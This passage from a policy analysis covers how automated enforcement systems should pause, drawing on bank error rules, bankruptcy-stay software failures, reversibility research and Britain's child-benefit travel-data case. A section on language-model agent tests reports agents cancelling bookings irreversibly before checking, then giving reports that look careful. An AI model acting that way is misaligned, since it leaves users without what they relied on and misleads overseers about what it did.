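Of the three options, halving the deductions has the lowest expected loss when the chance of error is between 15 and 50 per cent. The agency should continue deducting at the full rate if the chance is lower and stop if it is higher. In this example, an official who can only continue or stop would stop, which has a higher expected loss than halving.

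A lighter measure needs software that can apply it. If the payment system cannot change one family's deduction, the official has to stop the deduction altogether.

### Returning the money during the investigation

None of these measures helps someone whose money has already gone. US banks have to return it temporarily under Regulation E, which covers cash machine withdrawals, debit card purchases and other electronic transfers. The customer has 60 days from the statement that first shows the error to report it, which can be done by phone, and the bank must start investigating promptly and finish within ten business days (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*).

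A bank that needs longer can normally take up to 45 calendar days from the report, but only if it gives the customer a *provisional credit*. It pays the disputed amount back into the account with any interest, tells the customer within two business days and lets the customer spend the money. Suppose a customer reports on Monday 2 March 2026 that someone withdrew $600 from her account without permission:

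| Deadline | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Finish investigating or credit the money |
| 18 March | Tell her about the credit, if it paid on 16 March |
| 16 April | Finish the extended investigation |

If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. It must report the result within three business days of finishing the investigation.

The rule has several exceptions:

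- **Small holdback.** The bank may keep back up to $50 if it has reason to believe that the transfer was unauthorised, because the customer may be liable for that much.
- **New accounts.** If the transfer took place within 30 days of the first deposit, the bank has 20 business days before it must credit the money and 90 calendar days to finish.
- **Foreign transfers and debit card purchases in shops.** The bank has 90 calendar days to finish, but must still credit the money after ten business days.
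- **Missing confirmation.** The bank can ask a customer who phoned to confirm the report in writing. If the confirmation does not arrive within ten business days, no credit is due.
- **Brokerage credit.** Accounts under the federal rules on securities credit from brokers are exempt from the credit.

Banks have little room to add exceptions. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* says that a bank may not wait for the written confirmation before it starts investigating. Callaway (2025), answering a question in the *ABA Banking Journal*, a trade magazine, confirms that the credit is due even if the bank has closed the account for fraud. When a customer denies authorising a transfer, the bank has to prove that they did.

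If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back after explaining its findings in writing. For five business days after the notice, it must honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. Alternatively, it can tell the customer the date it will take the money and wait five business days before doing so. Sonbuchner (2025), in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, notes that waiting may be simpler for the bank and gives the customer more freedom to use the money.

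An enforcement agency could likewise decide a challenge within two weeks or return what it has taken. This would give it the same reason to hurry as an automatic pause would. In the example of the family whose benefit stopped, a credit after two weeks would have prevented nearly all the irreversible harm, which had reached only 60 by then. The main risk is that someone spends the credit and can't repay it. Agencies can usually recover such money from later benefits or tax refunds, but they would need an exception, which Regulation E lacks, for large sums where there is specific evidence of fraud.

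Regulation E itself would not have helped the family. It covers some government benefit accounts, but it corrects faulty transfers, not an agency's decision that someone is no longer entitled to payments.

Banks don't always follow the rule, either. Sonbuchner, a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that examiners have found provisional credits that were late, missing or short of the interest due, though he does not say how often. He suggests that banks search their logs for investigations that ran past the deadline without a credit. A public agency could use the same check to find pauses that its software did not carry out.

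### Following a hold through the software

In a computer system, a pause becomes a *hold*, a mark on a case that tells programs to skip certain steps. A workable procedure has seven parts:

1. When a challenge arrives, record the time and place a hold that names the steps it stops.
2. Find every linked record, including the person's other accounts and any debt that another program has calculated from the case, and place the hold there too.
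3. Reopen each record to confirm that the hold has saved.
4. Cancel the steps waiting in the queue. Recall payments in transit, or return them if it is too late.
5. Send the hold to every debt collector, bank and credit agency with a copy of the case, and keep sending it until each one confirms.
6. Immediately before each later step, have the program read the hold. If the hold covers the step, or the program cannot read it, skip the step and alert an official.
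7. Every night, compare what the programs did with the list of holds. Reverse any step that should not have happened and find the cause.

Decades of US bankruptcy cases show how holds fail. When someone files for bankruptcy, most debt collection must stop at once, without a judge's decision. This *automatic stay* works much like an automatic pause, although the debtor might not dispute the debt. Creditors' software has nevertheless kept sending demands for payment, and court rulings describe what went wrong in unusual detail.

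A hold can fail because the system doesn't save it. In *James Defeo, Jr. v. Winyah Surgical Specialists, P.A* (2022), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, District of South Carolina, a lawyer phoned a surgical practice to say that a patient had filed for bankruptcy. The office manager ticked "Don't Send Statements" and "Exclude From Collections" in the patient's record, but the settings apparently did not save. Over the next five weeks the practice received two more sets of bankruptcy papers, and nobody reopened the record. In February 2021 the billing system sent the patient a demand for $910. After he sued, the manager ticked the boxes again, then closed and reopened the record to check that the settings had saved.

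A hold can also stop the wrong steps. The IRS used one code to record a bankruptcy and another to freeze collection. In *In re Jove Engineering, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service*, Judge Smith (1996) explains that staff usually left out the freeze because it also kept the computer from crediting payments of newer taxes. For Jove, an Alabama company, they entered only the bankruptcy code. The IRS then sent Jove a request for $112,433.65 and two notices threatening to seize its property. The agency had a legitimate reason to keep accepting payments, but it needed a hold that stopped demands for old debts while still allowing payments of new taxes.

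A correctly placed hold can still fail if one program does not read it. The law firm Bradley (2022) describes a credit union that marked a bankrupt customer's account for no collection and informed the credit agencies. The credit union still sent a computer-generated statement telling the customer to pay the overdue amount immediately.

A stop on one account may also fail to reach the same person's other accounts. A debt collector in Washington state had filed the bankruptcy notice of Michael P. Campion under "Mike P. Campion". According to *Associated Credit Services, Inc. v. Michael P. Campion* (Klein, 2003), its program matched people by surname and the first three letters of their first name. When the company took on another debt under "Michael", the program compared "Mic" with "Mik" and found no match. It raised no warning, and the company garnished his wages. A looser search would have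 found him but would also place holds on some other people's accounts. That is the smaller error if an official checks doubtful matches within a few days, because those people's payments arrive slightly late and nobody loses wages.

Outside organisations may act on old information. Quimbee's case summary, *Flynn v. Internal Revenue Service (In re Flynn)*, describes a woman whose bank account the IRS wrongly seized after she filed for bankruptcy. An IRS office admitted the mistake and agreed to fax a release to her bank, but the bank did not receive it until the following week because of fax problems. In the meantime, her cheques bounced and she cancelled her son's birthday party. An agency that measures how fast it grants pauses should therefore count the time until the last organisation has acted on the pause.

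Staff can have outdated information too. The IRS finally froze collection from Jove on 23 May 1993. An officer who had received the file before the freeze still visited the company on 1 June and left a note warning of enforcement.

Payments in transit need a cut-off for disputes. Under the credit card rule, the company must stop an automatic payment of a disputed amount if it receives the dispute at least three business days before the payment date. If the dispute arrives later, the company can let that payment go through but must stop the next one. Letting one payment through is tolerable for most card bills. But if a challenge comes too late to stop a deduction that takes a family's rent money, the agency should return the money within days.

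A program that can't read the list of holds should normally wait, since an outage of a few hours would delay debt collection by only that long. For a suspension that keeps a dangerous driver off the road, the safer default is to leave it in force until an official has checked the case.

Small failure rates add up because a case passes through many programs. Suppose a hold blocks each of five later steps 99 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. The hold then blocks all five steps in about 95 per cent of cases, so roughly 490 of every 10,000 people with a pause face at least one step that should have been blocked. The nightly comparison is meant to find these people before they have to complain.

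The comparison works only if the log records what the programs did. In *Defeo*, the surgical practice had a note, timed at 3.02 p.m. on the day of the lawyer's call, saying that it should send no more bills. The note proved that the staff meant to stop billing, but not that the software had stopped. A useful log records when the hold took effect, when each program checked it and what the program did next. Kenya's transport authority could have used such a log to answer the contempt application against it.

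### "The computer did it"

Creditors have often argued in court that they should not be liable because their software sent the demand without anyone intending it. Individuals can recover damages only for a "willful" violation of the bankruptcy stay. Most courts consider a violation willful if the creditor knew about the bankruptcy and intended the act itself, such as sending bills by computer, even if no one intended to break the law.

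The defence failed in a New Hampshire case over Paul McCormack's mortgage. A court had allowed Chase Manhattan Mortgage, which managed the loan, $700 in legal fees under his repayment plan. For about three years Chase kept recording a higher amount as owed, although McCormack complained and employees promised corrections. Its witness testified that the software could not record payments under the plan separately. Yacos (1996), in *McCormack v. Fed. Home Loan Mortg. Corp. (In Re McCormack)*, called the "computer did it" defence a "nonstarter", because people control the computer and could have reprogrammed it. The judge added that if reprogramming really was impossible, Chase's employees could have kept the records by hand in a ledger.

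Yacos inferred a conscious decision by the company from its programming and other actions taken together, so he did not need to find an employee who had decided to break the rules. This matters for automated enforcement, where often no individual has decided anything about the case. He suggested that a less sophisticated business might escape punitive damages, but not a large mortgage company.

Other judges have reached similar conclusions. Klein saw no practical difference between an inaccurate program and an inaccurate clerk, since the employer bears the risk of both. In *Jove*, the appeals court held the IRS in contempt because the agency knew its computer setup would inevitably lead to violations. The IRS had given debtors a phone number to report wrongful seizures, but the court refused to make them responsible for policing the agency. Kenter's *Computers Are People Too* describes a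 2014 ruling in Wyoming against the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that lends to companies. Its computer had sent a collection notice to a bankrupt manufacturer even though the agency had tried to stop collection. The court did not accept that attempt as a defence, but it left open how much the agency should pay.

A minority of courts have been more lenient. Two North Carolina rulings found no wilful violation where a clerical error did no harm and the creditor corrected it quickly. This leniency has some merit, because a single mistaken letter may cause little more than annoyance. But as Klein pointed out, good faith can reduce the damages without excusing the violation. The majority rule also puts the risk on the party that can repair the software.

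What people actually received varied a great deal:

| Case | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *McCormack* (1996) | Kept disallowed legal fees on the account | $3,600 in damages, $8,000 in legal costs, $10,000 in punitive damages |
| *Jove* (1996) | Let tax demands and seizure threats continue | Legal costs, for a lower court to calculate |
| *Campion* (2003) | Missed a bankruptcy notice under "Mike" | $251 in damages, $6,735 in legal costs |
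| *Defeo* (2022) | Sent one medical bill | $16.76 for mileage, $2,515.45 in legal costs |
| *Jennings* (2026) | Sent two notices to vacate a home | Nothing |

These rulings show that liability alone has not stopped holds from failing. In *In re Matthews*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court, Southern District of Alabama, the IRS took at least eight wrongful steps over two years, including seizing two tax refunds, and blamed a mistake or computer error. We can't estimate from these rulings how often holds fail, because disputes rarely reach a judge when the software works or the debtor gives up.

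Lawsuits are also a clumsy way to enforce a pause. Defeo's lawyers asked for $17,500.45 over one bill, and the judge cut this heavily because they had kept litigating after the practice stopped billing him and offered to settle. The judge noted that one of the lawyers had filed more than a hundred such suits in 30 years, apparently in large part for the fees.

According to FindLaw's *In re Jennings* (2026), a landlord's representative was learning to use new property software when she accidentally sent every tenant, including Martisha Jennings, a notice to leave within 30 days. She told Jennings to ignore it, but five days after the first notice the system sent another, threatening eviction proceedings unless Jennings paid within five days. The judge found the violation wilful but awarded nothing, because Jennings did not come to the hearing to prove her losses. Jennings, who represented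 herself and had no car, had asked to attend remotely, but the judge refused because she had not filed her exhibits or a joint statement with the landlord on time.

A fixed payment would suit both kinds of case better. If the nightly comparison shows that a program took a step despite a hold, the agency could reverse the step and automatically pay the person a set amount. The person could still claim for larger losses. The payment would also give the agency a reason to repair its software. US courts cannot order federal agencies to pay punitive damages for violating the bankruptcy stay, so a large agency may find it cheaper to pay an occasional legal bill than to rewrite a program. An outside auditor should check the comparison, because having to pay for each failure also gives the agency a reason not to find them.

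## Can an automated system recognise that it should stop?

The holds described so far begin when someone files a challenge or an official orders a pause. Software could also start a hold itself, when it estimates that the next action cannot be undone or when there are signs that many of its recent actions are wrong. Computer scientists have studied how software can recognise irreversible actions mostly in simulated worlds, while detecting frequent errors needs little more than ordinary statistics.

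### Estimating whether an action can be undone

The early work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal loses no reward by breaking a vase on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent rules out future possibilities.

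They start from *reachability*, *R*, a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from one state of its world to another. *Relative reachability* compares the agent's actual state with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*), 0).

Suppose an agent could still reach all ten states of a small world if it did nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only four of them, the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so both pushes get the maximum penalty of 1 if neither can be reversed exactly. Under that measure, breaking one vase also gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

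In a simulated grid where the shortest route pushed a box into a corner, agents with the new penalty learned to take a safe detour, while agents with the older one took the shortest route. Their behaviour also depended on the baseline, the state against which the penalty compared the present. In another grid, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a diner. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. They left it alone when the baseline was what would have happened if they had not acted.

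Using inaction as the baseline would cause a problem in enforcement. A system that stopped a benefit would be penalised for stopping it, provided it could predict the consequences, but would receive no further penalty for leaving it stopped. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. They also calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they acknowledge is not feasible in worlds more complex than their grids.

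In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) found an easier way to estimate reversibility. If two situations always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably hard to reverse. They gave a neural network pairs of observations in random order and trained it to predict which came first. When the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method classifies the step as irreversible. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that agents normally lack the knowledge of physics they would need to work out reversibility directly.

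The estimate can be used either to reduce the agent's reward or to block an action so that the agent has to choose another. In one test, an agent could reach its goal along a stone path or across grass, which it would spoil. With blocking, it took longer to learn to reach the goal but spoiled no grass during training. With the reward penalty, another agent solved all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly placed box can make a level impossible to finish. But someone has to choose how certain the estimate must be before the program blocks an action. If the limit is too strict, the agent may never learn its task, and if it is too loose, irreversible actions get through.

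*When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on proactive interventions, extends the idea by training a similar classifier to check whether an agent's current state is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for using one threshold everywhere and comparing only observations close together in time, which obscures what happens over longer periods.

Both criticisms apply to benefits. In the example of the family that loses its home in the eighth week, a program that compares records up to four weeks apart would miss the eviction. A longer period would not help if the program has only payment records. Those records show payments stopping and restarting, so the program would probably learn to treat a benefit stop as easy to reverse.

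### Tests of language-model agents

Newer agents use language models such as GPT or Claude to carry out tasks with software tools, for example by cancelling a booking or changing a record. Unlike the earlier agents, they can read a letter from a landlord. Tests from 2026 suggest they are still unreliable at recognising when not to act.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a faulty tool or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent,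 and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 per cent.

Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available. They then reported that the rebooking had failed, but the traveller was left without a flight. A caseworker who read only the final message might think the agent had been careful.

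An agent can score low either by acting when it should have stopped or by getting the ordinary version of a task wrong. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, on models available by spring 2026. They found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of general skill at completing tasks, so an agency should not assume that a more capable model will be more cautious.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found the same late disclosure when a request could refer to more than one record. In one set of trials with the model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent mentioned the other possible record in 63 per cent of the runs in which it acted, but only after it had made an irreversible cancellation. That figure is for one model, and the effects found in these tasks did not reappear as predicted in a second type of task.

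A better checking procedure can help. Oh and Ok (2026) argue in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm it is right. Before each action that would change something, their procedure makes the agent list specific ways the action could be wrong and test them without changing anything. The agent acts only if it has ruled out every one. On a set of difficult tasks, the procedure's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's when the model used its extended reasoning mode and 25.2 points higher when it did not.

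Those figures measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but the procedure suits enforcement well. If a travel record suggests that a parent has emigrated, an agent looking for confirmation will find the outbound flight, while an agent trying to disprove this would check whether the parent still receives a salary from a local employer.

Given these results, an agency that lets such an agent change benefit records should not rely on the agent alone to stop in time. The payment system can block any order to stop a payment until the required checks are complete, whatever the agent has concluded.

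### Signs that many actions are wrong

Software can check for signs of widespread error without estimating the consequences of any single action. The simplest sign is missing data, such as an empty field, a file that did not arrive or a record that ends earlier than usual. The software can hold the cases that depend on that data. Another sign is a sudden rise in volume. If a system that normally stops 300 benefits a week is about to stop 1,400, the cause could be a mass change in people's circumstances or a fault, and a short hold gives someone time to find out which.

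A random sample shows how many actions are wrong, which neither sign does. Suppose an agency tolerates an error rate of 10 per cent. An experienced official checks 30 randomly chosen benefit stops against the original documents and finds nine wrong, where the tolerated rate would produce about three. If the error rate were 10 per cent, the probability of finding nine or more would be the sum of C(30, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(30 − *k*) for every *k* from 9 to 30, which is about 0.2 per cent. The actual error rate is therefore very probably above 10 per cent, and the system should pause.

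An agency should set the error rate it tolerates by comparing the harms. For the family in the weighing example, a pause was justified at error rates above 44 per cent if the review took six weeks, and above 7 per cent if it took eight. An agency with slow reviews should therefore tolerate far fewer errors.

If the agency repeats the check every week, it has more opportunities for a false alarm, meaning a pause although the error rate is still 10 per cent:

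| Errors in 30 cases that trigger a pause | False alarm in one check | At least one false alarm in 52 weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 2.6% | 74% |
| 8 or more | 0.8% | 33% |
| 9 or more | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 or more | 0.05% | 2% |

If the agency checked the system only once, seven errors would be reasonable grounds for a pause. With weekly checks, the same threshold would probably stop the system at least once a year even if it was working as well as expected, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarm. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, the agency has to raise the threshold to ten errors.

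A stricter threshold misses more real problems. Suppose the threshold is ten errors in a weekly sample of 30 cases. If the error rate doubles to 20 per cent, the sample will reach that threshold only about 6 per cent of the time, so the agency would take 16 weeks on average to notice. If it sampled 200 cases a week and set the threshold at 35 errors, it would notice in the first week about 83 per cent of the time, and false alarms would stay about as rare. Checking the larger sample takes more staff, but that can be justified for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a week.

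The overturn rate requires no extra data collection, but the people who challenge are not a random sample. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 people challenged a benefit stop and 40 won, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all the unchallenged stops were right, to 94 per cent, if they were all wrong. People with a clear mistake in their file have more reason to challenge, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. The overturn rate is pushed down when the process deters wronged people from challenging.

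The rate can also change when the quality of decisions has not, for instance because a charity starts helping people with strong cases. It also lags behind the decisions because it depends on rulings. A sharp rise is still a good reason to draw a random sample immediately, and that sample should include people who never complained.

### Child benefit and the travel records

In 2025 Britain stopped some families' child benefit, and the case shows what such signs could have achieved. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find parents who had moved abroad and were no longer entitled to it, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline passenger data. Most of what follows comes from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation of the scheme by the National Audit Office,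 the public spending watchdog.

HMRC says that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, so this was not fully automated enforcement. But staff stopped the payment as soon as they opened an enquiry about a match, and only then asked the family for evidence.

A 2024 pilot had gone well by HMRC's standards. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that the parent was still working in Britain, and ruled out about one match in eight. HMRC then suspended 3,656 payments and found 61 per cent of those claims ineligible.

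For the August 2025 rollout, HMRC dropped the initial payroll check because the experienced staff were unavailable and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. The travel data also covered the previous five years instead of twelve months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. HMRC suspended payments in 23,794 cases. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that by 27 July 2026 about 14,400 of these families had proved eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, ineligible.

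Other published counts differ. The Detail's early report, *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, gave a figure of more than 17,000 families with wrongly suspended payments. The National Audit Office's press summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives "over 8000", which probably leaves out the 5,327 families whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check.

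Even the final split between eligible and ineligible parents is uncertain. HMRC ended the benefit of parents who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. It later let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible parents may have passed the check.

#### The warning signs

HMRC knew from the start that the travel data were incomplete. The data recorded intended journeys, including cancelled ones, and covered only flights. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry could look like an emigrant, as could a parent in Northern Ireland who flew abroad and returned through Dublin and across the land border. The matching in effect treated a missing return flight as evidence that the person had not come back. The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish where someone lived without further enquiries.

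Some cases contained a contradiction that software could have detected by comparing two dates. The child was born after the parent had supposedly been abroad, so the absence was weak evidence about the current claim. Checking the dates in the incoming file would also have shown that it covered five years instead of one.

The number of new enquiries rose sharply, as did calls from parents:

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
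|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

Neither series would have been conclusive. HMRC had planned the increase in enquiries, so staff would probably have dismissed an alarm about their volume. HMRC also expected more calls. The share of calls had already reached 10 per cent in August, when few families were involved. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise.

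A random sample would have been much more informative. By mid-September, HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries and was about to increase the pace fivefold. One experienced official could have looked up 30 of those families in the payroll records. The late payroll check cleared 22 per cent of all cases. If the early cases were similar, the official could have expected to find six or seven parents who were evidently still working in Britain, with about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least three. In the pilot, staff had removed such parents before any payment stopped, so even three would have shown that something had changed.

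A sample of 30 would not have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 families that received an enquiry (90 per cent) were eligible. Those 826 families made up so small a share of the total that the sample would have contained about one of them. An agency that knows its data are weaker for one region should sample that region separately.

#### When HMRC changed course

In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament that HMRC realised in mid-October that dropping the payroll check had led it to open enquiries into the wrong people. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. In the two weeks from 13 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, about 40 per cent of the total. If the share of eligible families among these was the same as overall, stopping on 13 October would have spared nearly 6,000 eligible families.

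Stopping new enquiries did not help families whose payments had already stopped. HMRC checked payroll records for these families retrospectively, restored payments automatically where it found current employment, and set up a dedicated phone team. By mid-November it had resolved 76 per cent of the cases it eventually found eligible. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average. It backdated the payments and, by April 2026, had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

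The first results also show the danger of treating closed cases as a representative sample. Of the 11,800 cases HMRC had closed by the end of November, only 8 per cent were ineligible, suggesting that 92 per cent of the suspensions were wrong. By February the ineligible share was 41 per cent. Eligible parents had been easier to clear, through the payroll check or a phone call, while ineligible claims generally took longer to confirm. An official who relied on the November figure would have been right to pause the scheme but would have badly underestimated how many claims were ineligible.

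HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, a payroll check at the start, and data on ferries and the Channel Tunnel. It now gives parents at least a month to respond before it suspends anything. According to Marks, almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible. The other families were eligible but still faced enquiries despite the better checks, although the ineligible share may rise again as slower cases close. The month's notice may therefore protect more families than the better checks do.

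Paying the 9,300 ineligible families for four more weeks would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. At the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, it would have cost about £1 million, or £1.7 million if each family had two children.

### What the software cannot check

No version of HMRC's matching could have estimated how a suspension would affect a particular family, because travel and payroll records don't include rent arrears or illness. GB News' *HMRC warning* describes a mother whose benefit stopped after she supposedly missed a flight, when she was in intensive care with sepsis. An agency can ask about such circumstances on the challenge form, but it should not gather every household's medical and bank records to improve a reversibility estimate. Official grades of reversibility also miss these circumstances, because they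 describe a whole system.

A check can also repeat the error in the decision it is meant to test. The payroll check worked for HMRC because employers' records are independent of airlines' records. In the housing benefit example at the start, the payroll file contained the mistake, so checking it again would only have confirmed the wrong decision. HMRC's check also missed self-employed people, whom payroll records do not cover. A self-employed parent who had cancelled a trip could fail both tests. Reviewers of a random sample therefore need at least one source that the original decision did not use, and for some cases that will have to be the person affected.

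The agency also chooses the error rate at which the system should stop. In the pilot, 39 per cent of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. A limit of 10 per cent would have ended the scheme at that stage, but HMRC regarded the result as strong because its other child benefit checks were wrong about half the time. It also expected to save £14 for every £1 it spent, a ratio that leaves out the harm to eligible families.

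Even a limit of 39 per cent, the pilot's rate, would have shown that the rollout was suspending too many eligible families. At that rate, a random sample of 100 suspensions would include 51 or more eligible families only about 1 per cent of the time. At the rollout's rate of about 60 per cent, it would do so about 97 per cent of the time. But HMRC had set no such limit, and nobody had overall responsibility for the scheme. An agency should publish its limit before launch and let an outside body approve any increase. Otherwise, the agency can raise the limit whenever it does not want to stop.

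### Which pauses can software start?

Software can safely start a pause when the sign is easy to measure and a short delay does little harm:

| Sign | What software can do | What an official must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A required record is missing, or two records contradict each other | Hold the case before the action takes effect | Whether the action is justified |
| A data source fails or its coverage changes | Hold new actions that depend on it | Whether earlier actions were affected |
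| Weekly volume exceeds the planned limit | Hold the excess | Whether the increase is genuine |
| A random sample contains too many errors | Hold new actions under the same rule | Which earlier actions to pause or reverse |
| A claimant reports an eviction date before the expected ruling | Pause the benefit stop | Whether there is specific evidence of fraud |

The limits matter even when an increase is planned, as HMRC's was. Its managers could have capped new enquiries at 300 a week and required a sample with no errors before raising the cap.

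If pausing enforcement could do irreversible harm, the software should alert an official instead. Examples are a suspension for dangerous driving, a large payment to a suspected identity thief and a city's whole network of speed cameras. A person has to weigh the danger to others, because a count of errors doesn't measure it.

A person should also make any decision to refuse a pause. A program may find no sign of irreversible harm because it has no data on the household, and perhaps only the family knows that the rent is due on Friday.

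## How long should a pause last, and what happens when it ends?

Whoever starts a pause also has to settle when it ends. The three usual choices place the risk of a late ruling on different people:

| The pause lasts | If the ruling comes late | Works best for |
|---|---|---|
| Until a fixed date | The challenger faces enforcement before anyone has ruled | Wide pauses, and orders that bridge a few days |
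| Until the ruling | The authority waits, and so does anyone whom enforcement protects | One person's fine, debt or benefit |
| Until further notice | The same, and nobody has to look at the pause again | The first weeks of an emergency of unknown length |

In a single case, the pause should usually last until the ruling, because the authority can shorten it by deciding faster. If the challenger wins, the pause should continue until the authority has carried out the ruling. Years after losing in court, Idaho had still not fully done so. If the challenger loses, the pause should last a few more days so that she can ask a higher body for a new one.

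A fixed date suits a pause that covers many people, because someone must then reconsider it. But a fixed date is risky if enforcement resumes automatically, as Kenyan motorists found when mass licence suspensions followed the end of a court order. A review date is safer than an expiry date, because the decision-maker must either renew the pause or end it with notice.

### Trucking registrations since June 2026

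The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American lorry and bus companies, paused its biennial update requirement until further notice. The rule requires companies to confirm their details every two years, even if nothing has changed. According to *Motus problems lead to continued pause on biennial update requirement*, a report in the trade magazine Land Line, the agency normally deactivates the registration number of a company that fails to do so, and penalties can reach $10,000. After FMCSA moved registrations to a new system called Motus in May 2026, many companies reported problems, such as being unable to claim their own registration number.

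In June, FMCSA's *Temporary Suspension of USDOT Inactivation in Motus* (2026) announced that the agency had stopped deactivating USDOT numbers over updates due since 1 June, without anyone having to file a challenge. The agency promised more time and further guidance but gave no end date.

That was sensible in June. FMCSA could not know how long the repairs would take, and losing a registration can put a company out of work, while a few weeks' delay in confirming its details harms hardly anyone. But the pause only prevented new deactivations. A consultant told FreightWaves, a news site for the freight industry, that conflicting government records were already needlessly keeping some companies from operating.

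In mid-September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reported that the pause still had no end date. The agency promised only "ample warning" before resuming enforcement. In mid-October, Heller's *Motus has promise despite kinks* (2026), a column in FleetOwner, still listed login problems and registration errors. The trade press does not appear to have reported an end to the pause since then, though it may have ended without being reported.

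Such a pause does almost no harm at first, but the harm grows the longer it lasts. Updates are due every two years, so about a quarter of all companies reach their filing date within six months, and the records of those that don't file become less reliable. Some states also require local companies to update their federal records. Those states need the date of the latest update to tell how old a record is, but Land Line reports that FMCSA was still working on displaying it.

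FMCSA has previously let a temporary suspension last for years. In January 2017 it "indefinitely suspended" the dates on which existing companies had to start using an earlier registration system. According to FMCSA, it had still not introduced those phases by April 2026. But the agency has also set end dates. In February 2025, its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations; Correction* (2025) delayed enforcement of a rule until 20 March, less than four weeks later. The agency has also limited exemptions in state and regional emergencies to 14 days, after concerns about its long nationwide exemptions during the pandemic, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Limits Scope of Emergency Regulatory Waivers*.

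An agency that can't predict when a repair will be finished can still set a condition for ending the pause and a date for reviewing it. FMCSA could have said that the pause would end 60 days after 95 per cent of attempted filings had succeeded for four weeks in a row. It could also have promised to publish the success rate every two months, with its reasons for continuing the pause. Companies would then have known what to expect, and outsiders could have checked whether the pause was still necessary.

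### Restraining orders and administrative stays

Courts sometimes need a few days to decide whether to grant a pause. American judges can issue two kinds of temporary order to cover those days.

The stricter one is the *temporary restraining order*, which a judge can issue before the other side can respond. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's version of the rule, the judge must explain in the order why the harm is irreparable and why the order could not wait. It expires after 14 days at most, but the judge can extend it once for the same length for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. The judge must record the reasons for any extension.

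Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure discourages delay after a court issues a temporary order. The hearing on a longer injunction takes precedence over almost all other matters. If the party that obtained the order does not pursue its request at that hearing, the judge must dissolve it. With two days' notice, or less if the court allows, the other side can ask the judge to end the order.

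This works well between two companies with lawyers, but letting the order expire after 14 days would be harsh on a claimant whose hearing the court had postponed. The rule published by the North Dakota Courts avoids this by allowing a judge to extend the order until the earliest possible hearing and then for up to 14 days to decide, or longer for good cause.

Judges are much freer with an *administrative stay*, which typically suspends a lower court's ruling while an appeals court decides whether to suspend it for the whole appeal. Bayefsky (*Administrative Stays*, 2022) found no settled limit on how long one may last. A stay in a case about homelessness in Los Angeles lasted more than four months. Bayefsky suggests that once a stay is in place, judges may take longer to decide the request to suspend the ruling for the whole appeal, because it is less urgent.

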